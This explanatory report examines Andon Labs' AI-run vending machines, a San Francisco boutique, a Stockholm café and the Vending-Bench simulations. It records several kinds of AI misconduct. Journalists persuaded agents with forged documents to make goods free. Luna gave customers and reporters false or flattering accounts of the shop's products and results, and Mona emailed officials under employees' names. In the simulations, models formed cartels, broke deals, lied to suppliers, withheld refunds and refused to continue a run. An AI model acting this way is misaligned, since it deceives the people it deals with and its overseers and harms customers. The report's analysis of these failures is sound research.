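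The first version, on Sonnet 3.7, followed its rules while only a few colleagues had access. Then Stern opened the Slack channel to nearly 70 journalists, who used long conversations and invented company rules to persuade the agent to make everything free. Around the same time, it approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. The shop was soon more than $1,000 in the red, though Stern later returned the PlayStation. A new PlayStation costs several times the $80 limit, so a person presumably let that purchase through.

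After a week, Anthropic switched to the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and a CEO agent, Seymour Cash. Seymour Cash ended the free offer, and for a while Claudius refused to lower prices or take special requests. Then a journalist produced forged documents that appeared to come from the company's board. Claudius told Seymour Cash, which discussed the news with Claudius and eventually accepted it. Everything became free again, and the business went bankrupt.

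At about the same time, Anthropic was reporting much better figures from its own offices. The software was similar in both places, but the newsroom's customers had only just begun to look for weaknesses, while Anthropic's had been doing so for months. The improvement in the second phase therefore seems to depend heavily on customers mostly acting in good faith.

One determined customer was enough to change the prices for everyone. Few people would spend hours arguing with a vending machine, as the journalists did, but a shop that is open to the public will eventually get a customer who would.

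Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent's context window may have filled up, causing it to lose track of its goals and rules. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the test, also said that the model had fewer safeguards than the public versions of Claude. Stern considered the test a complete disaster. Graham saw the failures as problems to fix and said that earlier models would have done far worse. The second version at least resisted for a time, though Stern's account does not show whether it lost less money than the first.

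### The office machines in 2026

By June 2026, most of the leading AI companies had a vending machine run by Andon Labs' agent, according to Petersson. The agents at Anthropic were using the latest Sonnet model. The San Francisco business had outgrown its first fridge and now had several shelves, and the newest machines had drawers for customers' special orders. The founders said that Claudius less often quoted prices that were too low, so it needed less restraint from Seymour Cash. Seymour Cash now had its own job running new projects, much as Clothius had had its own job from the beginning.

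Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the vending business eventually became profitable. Petersson told Lichtenberg in June that after six months the first machine was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring", and that after a year he did not think humans could do much better.

The December results support part of this, because the business had mostly stopped making weekly losses by then, and the models have improved since. Fortune's test before its conference went better in one respect than the test at the Wall Street Journal. The agent refused requests for firearms and marijuana and rejected a forged letter that claimed official approval. But Claudius had already turned down dangerous goods in 2025, so this is weaker evidence that a newer agent would resist pressure for a discount. Fortune's agent also lost track of orders when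 many people messaged it at once, which a competent human buyer with a simple list might have avoided.

Nobody has published accounts that would show whether the office machines make money after all their costs. Anthropic did not explain in its December report which costs it subtracted to calculate profit. Andon Labs' staff restock the machines, and the models cost money to run. In a talk in mid-2026, Petersson showed that the company's San Francisco boutique had spent $15,744 on tokens between early March and late June, almost as much as its revenue of $17,194. An office machine could make a profit on its snacks and still lose money once its owner had paid for the model and the labour.

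There is also no human manager to compare the agents with. In the Latent Space interview, which appeared two days after Lichtenberg's article, Petersson said models were still "way worse" than a human at his company's simulated vending business, but the human score there is the company's best guess at what a decent manager would earn. In his mid-2026 talk, he acknowledged that comparison is also difficult in a real office, because no one can repeat the same months there with a different manager.

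His claim is easiest to believe in a narrow sense. An office fridge has a limited number of customers, and even Seymour Cash's ambitious target was only $15,000 in sales a quarter. A skilled human manager could not add much to that and would expect a salary. So the agent could be the better choice for the owner even if it did the job worse, as long as the model and the people who help it cost less than the manager. Andon Labs could test this by giving a person one of its machines to run, with the same budget and similar customers, and publishing both sets of accounts.

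## How has the AI-run boutique in San Francisco fared?

Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco's expensive Cow Hollow district, sells candles, books, mugs and other gifts. It took in about $20,000 in its first five months, which is less than three months' rent at $7,500 a month.

Like the vending agents, the shop's agent, Luna, had the basic task of making a profit. It had a starting budget of $100,000, which it could spend with a debit card. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), the shop, at 2102 Union Street, is formally a subsidiary of Vendings and Stuff, which Andon Labs owns and which has the same name as Claudius's vending business.

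Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the shop opened and on the newer Claude Fable 5 by July, according to a News Anyway report based on Andon Labs' blog. In mid-August, Stan still listed the model as Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs may have switched back, but Stan was more likely relying on earlier coverage.

Reports also disagree about the opening date. News Anyway gives 1 April, while a New York Times article, which The Star in Malaysia ran as *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), gives 10 April. The later date is more likely because the New York Times reporter visited the shop and interviewed the founders that month, and KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* described the shop in late April as less than two weeks old. Andon Labs published its launch post on 9 April, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*.

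### Fitting out and stocking the shop

Luna decided on a boutique for "slow living" that sold notebooks, board games, art prints and other things that don't need a screen, and offered free coffee. Luna wrote on Andon Market's website that it was beautiful for such a shop to come from something that had never smelled a candle.

Luna found painters on Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review, according to the Ukrainian site bzh.life, which summarised an April report by Bloomberg. It also applied for a loan, though the outcome is unclear. News Anyway adds that Luna signed up for rubbish collection and arranged a security system. Luna seems to have done this work fairly well. Most of it consists of searching, writing messages and paying, which an agent can do without seeing the shop. But Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) mentions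 an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan, too far away to work at the shop on Union Street.

Luna did worse at choosing stock. The New York Times reporter found two boxes of an imitation Connect Four game, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles in various shapes and scents. The shop had empty windows and no sign out front. Luna had designed a smiley face as the logo, but on some of the T-shirts, hoodies and mugs only a circle had printed. In iter.ca's *I went to the AI-run store in SF*, a customer who visited in April reported a much smaller selection than the website listed and guessed that Luna was still stocking up.

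Luna kept ordering more candles. It also ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise, a mistake an agent could easily make if it remembered the purchase but not the reason for it. The founders told the New York Times that they were less impressed with Luna's memory than with the employee handbook it had written.

Memory may not explain the candles, though. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna described a similar habit of reordering bottled water without checking whether the shop needed it. When Leah Stamm, the Andon Labs employee who works with Luna most closely, asked it to think the order through, Luna cancelled it and offered customers tap water instead. If Luna's account is right, it could reason well enough about the water but didn't do so until a person asked.

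### Prices and the telephone

Nothing in the shop had a price tag. Resident lists this among the operational problems, but the founders told the New York Times that they left the tags off so customers would have to talk to Luna. To buy something, a customer picks up a telephone receiver attached to an iPad, says what they want and hears the price. The customer who wrote for iter.ca instead scrolled through dozens of other items on the tablet to find theirs, and paid by card. The shop does not accept cash.

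Sources confirm that the phone call is not technically necessary and that Andon Labs wants people to experience buying from an AI. Requiring the call is reasonable for an experiment but probably hurts sales, since some people will put a mug back rather than phone an AI to ask the price. Andon Labs, not Luna, is responsible for any sales lost this way.

Luna set the prices, and visitors found them high. In April, a mug cost $28, a small portion of pistachios $14 and a bar of soap $10. In September, the shop was charging $48 for Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, which normally sells for $25, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026).

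Luna's suppliers may be part of the reason. etailment reports that an employee said many of the goods came from Amazon, and Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* also says that Amazon seemed to sell most of them. A shop normally buys books at a wholesale discount and sells them at the list price. If Luna paid about $25 for the book, it had to charge far more than the list price to make a normal margin. At $48 it would keep 48% of the price, but customers can check Amazon's price on their phones.

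Backlund told Observer in the spring that Luna was good at setting prices. That is true in one respect, because Luna protects its margins much better than Claudius did in its first months. Luna told Sherwood News that it paid $162 for a tungsten cube and charged $225, whereas Claudius had sold its cubes at a loss. Luna also resisted haggling. A clerk told Sources that what customers did most consistently was ask for a discount. One customer, Elliot Lee, tried to bargain over a $75 hoodie and find out the shop's margins while the Axios reporter was there, but failed at both.

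This is an improvement, although resisting one man with a hoodie is much easier than resisting 70 journalists with forged documents. But refusing a discount helps the shop only if the customer still buys at full price.

### Closed days

Luna scheduled no staff for the shop's second day, according to Moneywise. It also arranged for a technician to come early one Sunday and meet an Andon Labs employee who was not working that day. At first it scheduled too few people for busy weekend hours, but it corrected this after talking to the team, bzh.life reports. Muddled schedules had just closed the shop for three days when the New York Times article came out in late April.

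Later closures had more to do with employees arriving late. One morning in July, an employee told Luna to expect a half-hour delay, then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna recorded this as "no issue". Andon Labs also wrote that another worker's repeated lateness had left the shop closed for hours and eventually led to a dismissal (Barmann, 2026, *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*).

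The shop owes rent even when it is closed. Three days' rent is about $750, roughly the gross profit the shop could have made on everything it had sold by late April. Closures also put off people who have made a special trip, and they were an important part of the shop's customer base in the spring.

### What Luna says about the shop

Luna's statements are an unreliable guide to how the shop is doing. According to Resident, Andon Labs found that Luna had told callers about a tea order from a particular supplier, although the shop sold no tea. Some weeks later, Luna told Sherwood News that tea was among the products that sold more units than the tungsten cube. The shop may have started stocking tea by then, but a version of its website from shortly before Mother's Day lists honey, olive oil, pistachios, chocolate and coffee, and no tea.

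Luna had also promised to call the Sherwood News reporter back, but its phone system only receives calls. When the reporter pointed this out, Luna apologised and said that it had not properly briefed Wren, the voice agent that speaks to customers. Wren seems to depend on Luna for much of what it knows about the business, so some of the false statements may have come from Wren filling gaps in what Luna had told it.

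Luna also took a rosy view of its own performance. It wrote to the New York Times that the shop's mix of technology and warmth was "resonating", although the shop was losing money and had just been shut for days. It also told KTVU that it could make a profit within three months. The founders thought this unlikely, and in mid-August, almost four months later, Stan reported that the shop had still not made a profit.

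### Following the money

In the spring, Backlund told a television reporter that Luna "is making a profit", according to ABC7 New York's *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*. Nothing in the published figures supports this. He may have meant only that the shop sold goods for more than it paid for them, which is a much lower standard.

The first reported loss, of $13,000, is also misleading. Particle.news' *AI Agent Runs San Francisco Store as Autonomous Boss* quotes the founders as saying that the shop had spent about $15,000 on stock and taken about $2,000 in sales. The difference matches the reported loss, so the figure seems to leave out rent and wages, and it counts all the unsold candles as worthless. Later figures come from several sources, including World Journal's *AI當老闆也會炒人 全美首店開業4個月卻虧4萬元*, a Chinese-language summary of a San Francisco Standard report.

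| Date in 2026 | Figures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late April | $15,000 spent on stock, $2,000 in sales | Particle.news |
| Spring | Costs of $14,300 a month and sales of $6,000 to $8,000, as estimated by Luna | Observer |
| Late June | $17,194 in sales, $15,744 in token costs | Petersson's talk |
| Mid-August | $40,000 lost | World Journal |
| Mid-September | Just over $60,000 left, about $20,000 in sales, about $20,000 in AI costs | etailment |

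Luna's estimate of its sales was accurate. Over its first 11 weeks or so, the shop took a little under $7,000 a month.

Sales then seem to have fallen sharply. The shop averaged about $220 a day until late June. If the September total is right, it took about $2,800 over the next 11 weeks, or $35 a day. That total is a round number and may have been a few weeks old. Even if the true total was $22,000, sales had fallen to about $60 a day. The San Francisco Standard's reporter also found the shop quiet, according to World Journal.

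Sales most likely fell because the novelty wore off. In *On Running a Real Business*, written 13 days after the opening, Luna acknowledged that some customers came out of curiosity and that this would not sustain a three-year lease. It predicted that quality would bring them back. Late openings and prices well above Amazon's may also have hurt sales. The newer model evidently did not prevent the fall, though sales might have been even lower without it.

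### What the bank balance leaves out

The shop's finances are weaker than its balance suggests. Luna started with $100,000 and took in about $20,000 from customers. If a little over $60,000 was left in September, the shop had spent just under $60,000 from the account. But five months' rent comes to $37,500, and paying one clerk for all the opening hours would cost about another $28,000. Together, these costs exceed what the shop spent from the account, even without counting stock or painters. Andon Labs must have paid at least some of the rent or wages from other funds.

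Rent is the likelier omission. The shop's lead employee told Axios that its backers would cover rent and operations for three years, so that the AI could learn without pressure to make a profit. (Axios wrongly calls Andon Labs an arm of Anthropic.) Without rent, the figures are consistent, since wages of $28,000 and the first $15,000 of stock leave about $17,000 for later orders, contractors and everything else. The balance also hardly changed between the mid-August and mid-September reports, whereas a rent payment would have reduced it by $7,500. But both balances are rounded, so this is only weak support.

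The AI costs probably come on top as well, since etailment describes them as a bill that Andon Labs has to pay to Anthropic.

By a rough estimate, the shop had lost almost $80,000 by mid-September, about twice the fall in its bank balance. Luna told Sherwood News that it aimed for a gross margin in the mid-30s per cent. At 35%, sales of $20,000 would leave $7,000 after paying for the goods, while rent, one clerk and the AI model cost about $85,500 over the same period. The estimate leaves out payroll taxes, contractors and any stock that Luna will never sell.

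### How much the shop would have to sell

The shop is open 56 hours a week, according to its website, or about 243 hours a month. Luna paid one worker $24 an hour and two others $22, so keeping one clerk on duty at about $23 an hour costs $5,600 a month. Rent brings the total to $13,100.

To break even, the shop needs monthly sales equal to these fixed costs divided by its margin. At an assumed margin of 50%, that is $13,100 ÷ 0.50, or about $26,200. At Luna's target of about 35%, it is about $37,000. The AI model adds roughly $3,000 a month in costs if the $20,000 bill covers the period from early March, when Petersson's figures begin.

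| Monthly costs to cover | Sales needed per day at a 50% margin | Sales needed per day at a 35% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Rent and one clerk, $13,100 | $860 | $1,230 |
| Rent, one clerk and the AI model, $16,100 | $1,060 | $1,510 |

The shop took in about $130 a day over its first five months. It earns $63 on each tungsten cube Luna sells, and would need to sell about seven a day to cover the rent and the clerk.

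Luna's own break-even figure, about $500 a day according to bzh.life, is much too low. It is close to $477, the estimated monthly costs of $14,300 divided by 30 days. Rent and one clerk account for most of that $14,300, leaving little for the cost of the goods. Luna seems to have counted all sales revenue towards rent and wages, but at its target margin only about 35 cents of each dollar would be left after paying for the goods.

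Buying fewer candles and making better schedules would not have saved the shop. To cover rent and one clerk, it needed at least six times its average sales, or about four times its sales in the spring, when newspaper and television coverage was bringing in customers. A competent human manager might have bought books at wholesale prices, put up a sign and noticed in May that sales would not cover costs, but could well have lost money too.

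An owner who served customers personally would have had a better chance. Without a clerk's wages or an AI bill, the shop would need sales of about $490 a day to cover the rent at a 50% margin, though the owner would earn nothing at that level. Luna cannot serve customers in person, so the shop has to pay for both the AI and a clerk.

Luna told Sherwood News that it was considering renting out the back of the shop, perhaps to an embroidery business. This may have been its most promising idea, since every $1,000 of monthly rent would replace the profit from $2,000 of sales at a 50% margin, or almost $2,900 at 35%.

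## How has the AI-run café in Stockholm fared?

Andon Café opened on 18 April 2026, about a week after the boutique, at Norrbackagatan 48 in Stockholm's Vasastan district. It drew curious customers in the spring, but by November it had stopped selling fresh food and was making very few sales.

The café's agent, Mona, first ran on Google's Gemini, though press reports did not give the version. By June, Andon Labs had switched it to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare how the two models ran the café, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). In November, Kenh14 mentioned a newer OpenAI model, which may be GPT-5.5 or a later upgrade.

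Andon Labs wanted to see how an agent would cope with European bureaucracy, according to *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*, a summary of its launch post by lukaspetersson. Hanna Petersson, a member of the company's technical staff, gave a broader reason in Dagens PS's *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona*. She wants to find out which ethical questions arise when an AI employs people. The company has said less about why it chose food, but much of a café's stock goes bad within days, so running one tests an agent in ways that running a candle shop can't.

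### Opening a business without an ID

Andon Labs signed the lease and sent it to Mona, which turned it into a prioritized list of tasks. PYMNTS reports that the critical ones were registering the food business, getting the landlord's approvals and meeting the deadline for a $13,000 deposit.

Mona could plan these tasks but could not always complete them, because it had no BankID, the electronic ID that people in Sweden use to log in to official websites and sign contracts. Banks issue BankID only to people. Published accounts don't describe how the café's company registered for tax, but a person at Andon Labs probably handled the registration, since the authorities' online services normally ask for an electronic ID.

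Food businesses in Sweden must register before they open or risk a penalty, according to The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot*. Hanna Petersson says Mona applied for the permits the café needed. It is unclear whether a person had to sign the food registration. Once the café opened, the baristas had to do the practical work of keeping the food safe.

Mona got the permit for outdoor seating through a police website that did not require BankID. The application needed a drawing of the seating, so Mona generated one without having seen the street, and the police sent it back for revision. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) objects that neither the police nor the café's suppliers had agreed to spend time on the experiment, and argues that a person should approve any action that affects outsiders.

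A similar difficulty led Mona to email the alcohol licensing department in employees' names. It reasoned that officials would reply faster to a human name.

The lack of an ID also affected the café's electricity contract. Many companies asked for BankID, so Mona signed a three-year, fixed-price contract with Vattenfall instead of looking for the cheapest supplier, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. A person with BankID could have compared more offers. The fixed price protects the café if electricity becomes more expensive, but three years is a long commitment for an experiment with no announced end date.

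Mona needed less help with the menu and the suppliers. Business Today (2026) reports that it found the coffee beans and set the prices, and one of the café's two baristas says he can add his own items to the menu. The menu was ordinary, with lattes, avocado toast, ham and cheese sandwiches, and cinnamon and cardamom buns.

### The baristas' shelf

The barista Kajetan Grzelczak put Mona's unnecessary purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. Andon Labs calls it the "Hall of Shame". It held 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves, nine litres of coconut milk and some industrial-sized bin bags.

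The purchase of 3,000 gloves got a lot of press attention but was a fairly harmless mistake. The café paid for them too early, but gloves don't go bad, and one barista using ten pairs a day would use them all in 150 days.

Ordering 120 eggs was a worse mistake, because the café had no way to cook them. Mona seems to have ordered what cafés generally need without checking whether this one had the equipment to use it. A list of the kitchen's equipment in Mona's standing instructions might have prevented this.

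Fresh tomatoes were spoiling before the baristas could use them, so Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones, which keep for years but are no good in a fresh sandwich. (Grzelczak told Dagens PS that 15 kg were on his shelf.) Smaller, more frequent deliveries or a sandwich without tomato would have been a better solution.

*Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Hanna Petersson blamed the strange orders on the limited context window. This could well explain why Mona placed ten separate orders with one supplier of disposable goods within 48 hours, which cost $106 in delivery fees. It does not explain the eggs or the tomatoes, because Mona could have recognized that they were unsuitable without remembering any earlier order.

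### Deadlines and food that spoils

Mona missed its main wholesaler's order deadline five times in the first two weeks. Each time it had to place an expensive emergency order with a grocery delivery service. When it missed a bakery's deadline, the staff bought pastries at a supermarket, according to the Israeli news site ynet.

The half-hour gap between Mona's working cycles makes such mistakes more likely. Suppose a bakery accepts orders for the next morning until 2 p.m., and a barista writes at 1:50 that the buns are running out. If Mona last ran at 1:45, it reads the message at 2:15, too late to order buns for the next day. The same delay would matter less at the boutique, where candles ordered half an hour late might arrive a day later, probably without anyone noticing.

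But the half-hour gap between runs can explain only orders that were late by less than half an hour. Mona has dozens of chances a day to order on time, so five missed deadlines in two weeks suggest that it often wasn't keeping track of the deadline while it could still order. Reminders like those in Anthropic's office shop would probably help more than shorter gaps.

One of the emergency orders arrived at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in on his day off. Nextgov/FCW describes an early Sunday delivery, possibly the same one, when the driver had no key or door code and nowhere to leave the boxes. Mona had not arranged for anyone to receive the goods. After making a mistake, it also tended to send suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY", asking them to change or cancel an order.

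Fresh food is also hard to manage for an agent that can't see or smell it. Grzelczak wanted a proper fridge for the sandwiches, but Mona looked up the price and bought a cheaper cold plate. Sandwiches that the staff had made in advance went bad before anyone bought them, and Mona stopped having them made in advance only after Grzelczak told it about the problem. Because spoiled food can make customers ill, the café depends much more on staff reporting what they see than a shop selling goods that keep, such as candles, does.

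Mona's messages to the staff were unreliable too. Nextgov/FCW reports that Mona booked an event for 150 people and forgot to tell the staff. The Ukrainian site InternetUA instead reports that Mona told a barista to expect 150 people for an event that did not exist. Either mistake is expensive because a café has to buy and prepare the food beforehand.

### A boom and a bankruptcy in the same month

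In mid-May, PYMNTS reported in a headline that Andon Labs had given an AI a café "and Business Boomed". A few days earlier, Landymore had reported in a headline that Gemini was "inexorably" driving the same café out of business. Both articles covered roughly the café's first three weeks.

The boom refers to sales of 44,000 kronor, or about $4,700, in the first two weeks. This was a respectable start, and more than the boutique took in a similar period, but sales alone don't show whether the café made a profit. The total may also include two unusual deals. One customer paid $952 for 300 codes that other people could exchange for free coffee, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If both payments are included, they made up 27% of sales. Mona deserves some credit for these deals, which brought in cash and publicity. But the café still had to make the 300 coffees,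 sold at about $3.17 each, and it could not expect such offers every fortnight.

Without the two deals, the café took about 2,300 kronor a day. Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026) put the number of customers at 50 to 80 a day, so each would have spent 29 to 46 kronor, roughly the price of a coffee. The number of paying customers was probably near 50, since some visitors had free codes and others may only have come to look.

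The gloomier headline is based on AP's figures, which PBS also published. The café had less than $5,000 left from a budget of more than $21,000. Landymore attributed this to needless supplies, but gloves and canned tomatoes can't have cost $16,000. According to AP, much of the money went on one-time set-up costs. The $13,000 deposit alone would account for most of the fall if Mona paid it from this budget, and a landlord normally returns a deposit at the end of a lease.

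| Date in 2026 | Figures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First two weeks | 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in sales | PYMNTS |
| About 11 May | More than $5,700 in sales, less than $5,000 left of more than $21,000 | PBS |
| Whole period on Gemini | About $9,000 in sales, about $38,000 spent | ynet |
| June | 18,486 kronor left of 300,000 | Nextgov/FCW |
| 12 November | Fewer than 10 purchases on most days | Tuutti |

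The June balance comes from a screen on the café's wall, which counts from 15 March, about a month before the opening. The screen shows a starting sum of 300,000 kronor. At the exchange rate PYMNTS used, this is almost $32,000, while AP's figure of $21,000 is about 200,000 kronor. Andon Labs probably added another 100,000 kronor when the first budget ran low, though no report says so.

By June the café had lost 281,514 kronor, or about $30,000. Totals from ynet give a similar loss of $29,000, so the later figures are probably sound. If AP's figures and the screen cover the same spending, the café lost roughly another 130,000 kronor in about a month, when most of the set-up should have been over. That makes it less likely that the early losses were mostly set-up costs.

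### The empty display case

In late April, *Would you take orders from a chatbot?* (Farrant, 2026) described hot coffee and fresh cinnamon buns. When the Nextgov/FCW reporter asked for a cinnamon bun in June, Mona had not ordered any, and most of the menu was unavailable. By then Mona was running on GPT-5.5 and checked the stock more closely, down to the number of boxes. Mona also asked the staff why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns and whether anyone had tried to sell that table some.

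Over the summer, Mona stopped buying pastries and fresh food. Rubel Ali, one of the two baristas, said Mona had noticed how much the café was throwing away. According to Kenh14, the only food left in November was a chocolate ball in plastic wrapping, which keeps at room temperature. Office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for something to eat and left, some saying they would not return. Kenh14's account fits the shortages Nextgov/FCW found in June.

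Mona's decision was wrong mathematically as well as commercially, because a café should aim for the most profit, not the least waste. Kenh14 recognises only the commercial mistake and calls the decision mathematically correct. Suppose a bun costs 15 kronor and sells for 40. If the café orders ten and sells six, it earns 6 × 25 = 150 kronor on those and loses 4 × 15 = 60 on the rest. It is 90 kronor better off than if it had ordered none, even though it throws away 40% of its buns. An extra bun is worth ordering whenever its chance of selling is above 15 ÷ 40, or 37.5%. When the café has no bun to sell, it also loses the sale of any coffee the customer would have bought with it.

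Demand may have fallen so far that even a small order of fresh buns was not worth the risk. In that case, the café could have kept frozen buns and heated them in its high-speed oven, if it had room for a freezer.

The decline probably had other causes besides Mona's decision. Many of the early customers came out of curiosity, as at the boutique. The café is also open only from 11 a.m. to 5 p.m., so it misses people who buy coffee on their way to work. The published figures can't separate these causes, or show whether the café would have done better with Gemini.

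Sales in November were far too low to support even a café with very low costs. Ten purchases a day at 50 kronor each bring in 500 kronor. If a barista costs the employer 200 kronor an hour, that income covers two and a half of the six opening hours and leaves nothing for rent, electricity, coffee beans or the AI model. By Tuutti's account, the model alone could cost a full day's takings.

The café was still open in mid-November. In early December, its owner, Andon Labs, listed it among the company's real-world projects in the navigation menu of its *Make Me a Million-Bench* page, but this is weak evidence that the café was still open then.

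## Do simulated businesses predict real ones?

Language models now make steady profits in Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated vending business, while the company's real café and boutique lose money. The simulation tests fairly well whether an agent can buy, price and restock for months without getting confused, but it is a poor guide to whether a real shop will make a profit, because the software supplies the customers and the agent has no staff to manage and almost no rent to pay.

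### The first version

Backlund and Petersson published the original Vending-Bench in February 2025. They suspected that models that did well on short, difficult tasks failed at long ones because they lost coherence, so they chose a job made of easy steps. The agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day for its machine's location. It had to order goods, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row.

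The simulation used a formula in place of customers. For each product, GPT-4o estimated a normal price, the usual daily sales and how strongly buyers would react to a different price. The software then adjusted sales for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety on offer, and added random noise. Backlund and Petersson did not report checking these estimates against a real machine's sales.

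Each model ran the simulation five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with an average net worth of $2,218, ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini with $907. A person who had never seen the task ran it once, for five hours, and reached $844. That run covered only 67 simulated days, so the comparison is rough. The person was sure they would not go bankrupt in other attempts, whereas no model could be relied on to avoid bankruptcy. Sonnet's worst run ended with $476, and every model had runs that failed.

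Net worth included unsold stock at its purchase price, so it overstated how well agents did when they bought too much. Of the ten runs by the two best models, only one finished with more cash than the original $500. In the highest-scoring run, Sonnet kept ordering new products when the machine ran low, even though it had plenty in storage.

Most of the collapses began when an agent tried to restock on the morning of the expected delivery date given in the supplier's email, before the goods had arrived. A person would have checked again that afternoon, but the agents tended to conclude that something was badly wrong.

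In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent decided to close the business, which it had no means of doing. When it noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, it sent a simulated email to the FBI reporting an "automated cyber financial crime". The software prompted it to continue, but it replied that the business was dead and that only law enforcement could deal with the matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku, convinced that a supplier had cheated it, threatened legal action with deadlines that shrank to one second. Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave up, but hundreds of messages later it noticed the date on a delivery email, worked out what had happened and started selling again.

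### Vending-Bench 2

The second version, from November 2025, keeps the $500 and the $2 daily fee but runs for a simulated year. The score is the final bank balance, so unsold stock counts for nothing. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* says that experience with the real machines inspired the new difficulties. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or change the terms after agreeing to them. Deliveries come late, a trusted supplier may go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders. Backlund told Observer that the boutique, too, is meant to improve the company's benchmarks.

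A model's score is its average final balance, normally over five runs. The best scores have nearly tripled since the version's early months:

| Results from | Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| By February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | Just under $5,500 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| By June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| By September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
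| 24 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| 24 September 2026 | Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| 24 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |

Small gaps in this table mean little. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7 by $245, but Andon Labs gives a margin of error of about $2,100 either way for Opus 5 alone. Newer models don't always do better. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 earned only $5,422.

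The last three results come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which also gives the price of running the models. A simulated year costs $810 with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. After subtracting this cost and the starting money, Astra still earns slightly more, about $14,200 compared with Sol's $13,800. The token cost is a small part of the takings with either model, whereas at the boutique it nearly equalled them.

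*Vending-Bench 2*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports the company's guess that a strong human player would earn about $63,000. If that is right, the best model earns about a quarter as much. The record has risen by about $822 a month, and at that pace models would need almost five more years to reach $63,000.

### Cartels, invented quotes and unpaid refunds

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send money, but each agent's score depends only on its own balance. Lubnina reports that in the July 2026 games, the agents knew their rivals were AIs but not which models they were. They could complain to a "management" that accepted every complaint but never acted on any.

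Those games were between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested that nobody sell drinks, which cost them $1.50 a bottle, for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, it lowered its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it cut its price to $2.14 as well. GPT-5.6 Sol then asked the management to fine or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking the agreement.

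One cent made such a difference because the simulated customers almost always buy the cheapest option, whereas few real customers would cross the street to save a cent. An agent that charges $2.14 gives up one cent of a 65-cent margin and takes nearly all the sales. This makes price agreements tempting, since agents would otherwise undercut each other until prices fell to cost, but it also makes the agreements easy to break.

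Opus 5 proposed or joined price agreements in all six of its games and broke 11 truces, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. It also sold goods wholesale to its rivals, offering a discount if they charged the retail prices it wanted and threatening a price war if they refused. GPT-5.6 Sol still won with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Opus 5's result as $11,182, but that is its average when playing alone.

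Earlier Claude models had behaved similarly. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* described how Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of water to $3, and how it steered competitors towards expensive suppliers. In a separate set of Andon Labs simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if the two models were equally likely to collude.

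Several models also lied to suppliers. Opus 4.6 told one that it was a loyal customer who bought from nobody else, though it had been buying from competitors all along, and got 40% off, according to the website Claude World. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower amounts. Andon Labs counts a false figure as a lie only if the true one was in the model's context window, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This rule is sensible because models also misremember prices.

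Opus 4.7 received hundreds of refund requests from customers with faulty goods and paid none. Opus 5 paid $8.54 in total over six games, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

Honest dealing does not seem to reduce earnings much. GPT-5.5 refunded every customer and quoted real prices to suppliers, and still earned more than Opus 4.7 when they competed. It did join price cartels in those games, but it accepted no cartel offers in later games against Fable 5. GPT-6 Astra has the highest solo score, and Andon Labs says it never lied.

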